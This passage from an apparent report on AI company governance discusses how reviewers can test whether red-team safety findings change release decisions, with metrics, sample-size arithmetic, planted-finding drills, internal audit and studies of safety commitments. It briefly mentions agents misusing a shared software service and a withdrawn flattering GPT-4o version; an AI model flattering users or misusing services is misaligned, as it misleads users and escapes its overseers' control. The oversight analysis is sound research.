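Critics on the other side doubt that an AI company should shape the rules at all. Writing about Amodei's first essay on the subject, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Amodei partly answers him in a second essay, arguing that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that states should remain free to pass stricter laws and that companies should stay liable for the harm they cause, but calls the standard Anthropic sets for the industry "woefully inadequate".

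The wording of the government's power could matter more than the rest of the plan. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic had shown lawmakers a draft that would let the government act only against imminent, catastrophic risks. Under such a rule, even if an evaluator discovered that a company had ignored its red team for months, officials could not act until a disaster was close. The term "unacceptable risk" in Amodei's November essay seems broader and would let them act sooner.

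Congress has not passed any of this. In September the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that encourages evaluators inside labs. Democrats will take control of both houses in January 2027 and have promised AI legislation. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass. Unless enough Republicans help override a veto, evaluators will probably keep working inside American AI companies only by invitation.

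## Checking whether findings change decisions

A director, auditor or outside evaluator with access to an AI company can easily confirm that it has rules about safety findings, but will find it harder to tell whether those rules affect what the company does. The reviewer can start by asking, for each serious finding, whether the company changed its plan or a named person overruled the finding on the record. A finding was not binding if the work went ahead and neither of these happened.

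### Rules that change nothing

Sociologists call a gap between an organisation's policies and its practices *decoupling*. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) argues that this common understanding is too narrow, because an organisation can also follow a policy faithfully without achieving its purpose. Bromley and Powell expect this most where results are hard to measure. For example, a red team might test every model and an executive might sign every report without any plan ever changing. A reviewer who checked only for tests and signatures would find nothing wrong.

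In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked on AI ethics at technology companies. Co-workers usually agreed with the ethics workers in principle, but concerns that threatened a launch date often went unaddressed. Product teams tended to consult the ethics workers late, sometimes after training a model and just before releasing it. One former intern's job was to find proof that ignoring a harm would cost the company more than preventing it, but he never saw any evidence that strong. He also had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganising.

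The researchers contacted more than 150 people to get these interviews, and people with a grievance may have been more willing to talk. Most interviewees dealt with problems such as unfair algorithms, not dangerous capabilities. But a reviewer at an AI company can easily check for the same obstacles by asking when testers first got access to each model, what executives' bonuses depend on, and who took over open findings after the last reorganisation.

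Ali and colleagues also cite a survey in which 80% of people who audit algorithms said they had made recommendations that nobody carried out. The 80% is a share of auditors, not of recommendations, so it would include an auditor who had 19 recommendations accepted and one ignored.

### Four measures

Suppose a company recorded 12 serious findings last year, none of which delayed a release. It changed a plan after six of them, executives overruled three, and nobody decided what to do about the other three.

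| Measure | How to calculate it | This company |
|---|---|---|
| Share of serious findings that changed a plan | Findings that made the company depart from a plan written before the test, divided by all serious findings | 6 of 12, or 50% |
| Override rate | Findings that a named person overruled, divided by all serious findings | 3 of 12, or 25% |
| Time from finding to decision | Days from a tester's first written note to a named person's decision | 4 days for each of the nine decided |
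| Share of overrides later regretted | Overrides that an uninvolved reviewer, six months later, judges mistaken on the evidence available at the time, divided by all overrides | 1 of 3, or 33% |

The three undecided findings should worry the reviewer more than any of these percentages. If the company released those models anyway, it did so without anyone taking responsibility.

A company can raise the first measure with trivial changes, such as adding a sentence to a model's documentation. The reviewer should therefore ask whether each change dealt with the danger, which the company's register of fixes ought to show. A score of 100% isn't necessarily good, since some findings are wrong. If every finding changes a plan, the testers may be raising only the ones they expect executives to accept.

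An override rate of zero has the same problem. Executives may have followed every finding, but testers may also have stopped raising hard ones, or managers may have relabelled serious findings as moderate so that nobody had to overrule them. The reviewer can have an outsider re-rate a random sample of the "moderate" findings, and can ask testers in private what they decided not to write up. A high rate is also ambiguous, because executives may be dismissive or the triggers may go off too easily.

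Average decision times usually leave out findings that are still waiting. If the three undecided findings have waited 120 days so far, the average for all 12 is already

(9 × 4 + 3 × 120) / 12 = 33 days.

The result also depends on which event the response time is measured from. OpenAI's leaders acted within about a day of learning that an intruder controlled the shared software service, but about 40 days after an internal team first saw agents misusing it.

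If the reviewer judged overrides by their outcomes, luck would distort the share counted as regretted, because a reckless override often does no harm. The company should also count the delays it later regretted. Otherwise it will have a record of the executives' mistakes but not the testers', and executives could fairly call the measure one-sided.

### What 12 findings can show

Since none of the 12 findings delayed a release, the reviewer might conclude that findings never do so at this company. But 12 cases are too few to show that. Suppose each serious finding has the same chance *p* of delaying a release, and the cases are independent. The chance that none of the 12 does so is (1 − *p*)¹². To find the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this equal to 5%:

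(1 − *p*)¹² = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22.

So the true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 22% of serious findings. Lowering the upper limit to 5% would take 59 findings without a delay. At 12 findings a year, that would take almost five years, and by then the company would have different models and probably different executives.

The cases may not be independent either. If the 12 findings concerned only three launches, and executives made one decision about each, the reviewer has three cases. The upper limit then rises to 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or about 63%. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) deals with a similar problem in studying how companies rewrite their safety frameworks. It covers hundreds of changes, but its main test comparing ways of announcing them treats each revised framework as one case.

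The reviewer could not judge whether the decisions were good from the rate of delay alone, even if it were precise. Removing the coding model's permission to delete files may have protected customers better than a month's delay. Or 11 of the findings may have been manageable while the twelfth should have stopped a launch. With only 12 cases, the reviewer can read them all. Each file should include the testers' first draft, the version the executive received, the plans before and after, and the reasons for the decision.

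The reviewer should choose some cases from the testers' own notes and bug tracker and follow them forwards, because a finding that never reached an executive may not be in the register. It also helps to pick a launch and work backwards, asking what anyone at the company knew about the model that day.

### Planting a false finding

Airports can test whether screeners notice threats without waiting for a real one. Weapons are rare in passengers' bags, and people are worse at spotting things they seldom see, so many X-ray machines insert a picture of a weapon or bomb into the image of a real bag. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes the feedback that follows. The machine shows a message if the screener detects the fake threat, misses it, or raises an alarm when nothing has been inserted.

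An AI company's auditor could write a realistic but false finding, give a director a sealed note explaining that it is a drill, and send the finding through the usual channels. This would test whether the finding arrives, whether anyone shortens it so much that it no longer makes sense, whether on-call staff pause the work, and whether somebody records a decision. The drill would be a poor test of whether an executive would give up a launch date, because the auditor would have to reveal it before the company delayed a real product.

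A company also can't use the drill to grade individual executives. A screener has to see about 100 inserted images before the results reliably measure that person's performance. A company that planted four findings a year would need 25 years to show one executive that many.

The greatest danger is that people stop believing real findings. If the company has 12 real serious findings a year and plants four false ones, a quarter of its serious warnings are false. An executive who has spent an evening on a false one may wait to find out whether the next is a drill. False findings can also be unconvincing. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* lists errors such as a threat that seems to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a bomb that appears to float at an odd angle. Screeners might learn to spot these errors instead of the bomb, and executives might likewise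 learn to recognize drills because they lack full transcripts.

A planted finding could also mislead colleagues into repairing a fault that doesn't exist, or end up in a report to a regulator. To limit the damage, the company can tell staff that drills happen, run only one or two a year, and reveal each within a day. A safer way to test most of the route is for the auditor to follow a real but minor finding, noting when each person receives it and what they change. This requires no deception and gets a real problem fixed.

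### Who should do the checking

The head of safety is badly placed to check whether the safety department has any influence. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes a separate team that examines how the company manages risk and reports to the board, not to executives. In a company with both roles, the chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the chief auditor tells it how far to trust that assessment.

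The auditors could attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether the company follows its safety framework in practice or only formally. Schuett also suggests that whistleblowers could bring complaints to the auditors, and so avoid giving confidential information to outsiders.

Schuett acknowledges that senior managers often find informal ways to influence their auditors, that audits can slow decisions, and that few people know both auditing and AI. Studies in other industries associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. But well-run companies may be more likely to hire good auditors, so these studies don't show how much difference auditors would make at an AI company.

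*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes audits of models, of the systems around them, and of governance, which includes release decisions, escalation and overrides. Gomez and colleagues consider governance audits the cheapest and least disruptive, and expect their results to stay accurate longest because governance changes infrequently. The assumption that governance changes infrequently looks doubtful after the summer of 2026, when OpenAI merged its safety and research groups and rewrote its rules on stopping tests. The paper also reports that major models come out about every 110 days, so a yearly audit would cover roughly three releases. An extra audit after any reorganisation or serious override would make sense.

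The European Union's code of practice requires companies that sign it to make someone responsible for checking how they manage the most serious risks, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. It does not specify whether employees or outsiders do the checking.

### What outsiders have found

Researchers outside the companies have mostly had to rely on published documents. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on promises made to the US government since 2023. The average was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. But the researchers gave a point only if a company had published evidence by the end of 2024. Companies have good reason to keep their security arrangements secret,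 so a zero could mean that a company broke its promise or that it kept the promise without publishing evidence.

The promises in companies' safety frameworks are often too vague to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and the median was 18%. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit, although a company may do more than it writes down.

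Vague wording in a safety framework now has legal consequences, because California's SB 53 requires major developers to follow the frameworks they publish and forbids misleading statements about whether they do (Fortune, 2026). In the dispute over how to read OpenAI's framework for GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project accused the company of breaking this law. The group writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that companies seem not to keep their commitments when these conflict with releasing a model. The group looks for violations, so its examples can show that this happens but not how often.

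Companies also change their promises without making every change clear. Zhu compared successive versions of seven companies' frameworks and found 306 significant changes to existing commitments, 75% of which weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. When companies published accounts of their revisions, they did not state exactly what had changed for 64% of significant changes, including new commitments. They mentioned the general subject of about half of these, leaving 30% of changes entirely unmentioned. Companies were more likely to leave a weakening unclear than a strengthening (70% against 52%).

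The exact percentages are uncertain because AI models helped classify the changes and only Zhu checked the classifications. But anyone auditing an old decision should use the framework in force when the decision was made, because a launch that broke the rules in March may look compliant under a version published in June.

Surveys of the companies have a different weakness because they rely on self-reporting. Five companies answered questions about their own practices for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), and the institute acknowledges that it can't verify their answers. Google DeepMind said it had fully implemented its safety framework, Anthropic and Meta said they had implemented most of theirs, and OpenAI said implementation was in progress. OpenAI's more modest answer might reflect slower progress or greater honesty. When asked about emergency drills, OpenAI described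 its procedures and cited its withdrawal of the flattering version of GPT-4o. Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, reported a full live drill in the past year, but the institute's reviewers gave it a D− overall.

OpenAI also answered that it had no written policy requiring it to notify an outside authority if tests showed that an unreleased model exceeded the company's own limit for unacceptable risk. Outsiders might therefore never learn of such a finding, let alone whether it changed anything.

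Published reports can show a test score, the safeguards a company describes and the date of a release, but they rarely show what the company had planned before the test, who objected, or what the first draft contained. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that public information seldom reveals whether a company softened or withheld a negative result. They want independent auditors to see internal records and interview staff, and they set out four levels of assurance. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, which Brundage and colleagues don't think is feasible yet. Auditors would also need protection from financial pressure, since a firm that earns most of its income from a few AI companies may hesitate to criticise them.

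An outsider without such access can still ask a company how many serious findings it neither acted on nor overruled on the record last year. A company that keeps a proper register could answer within minutes.
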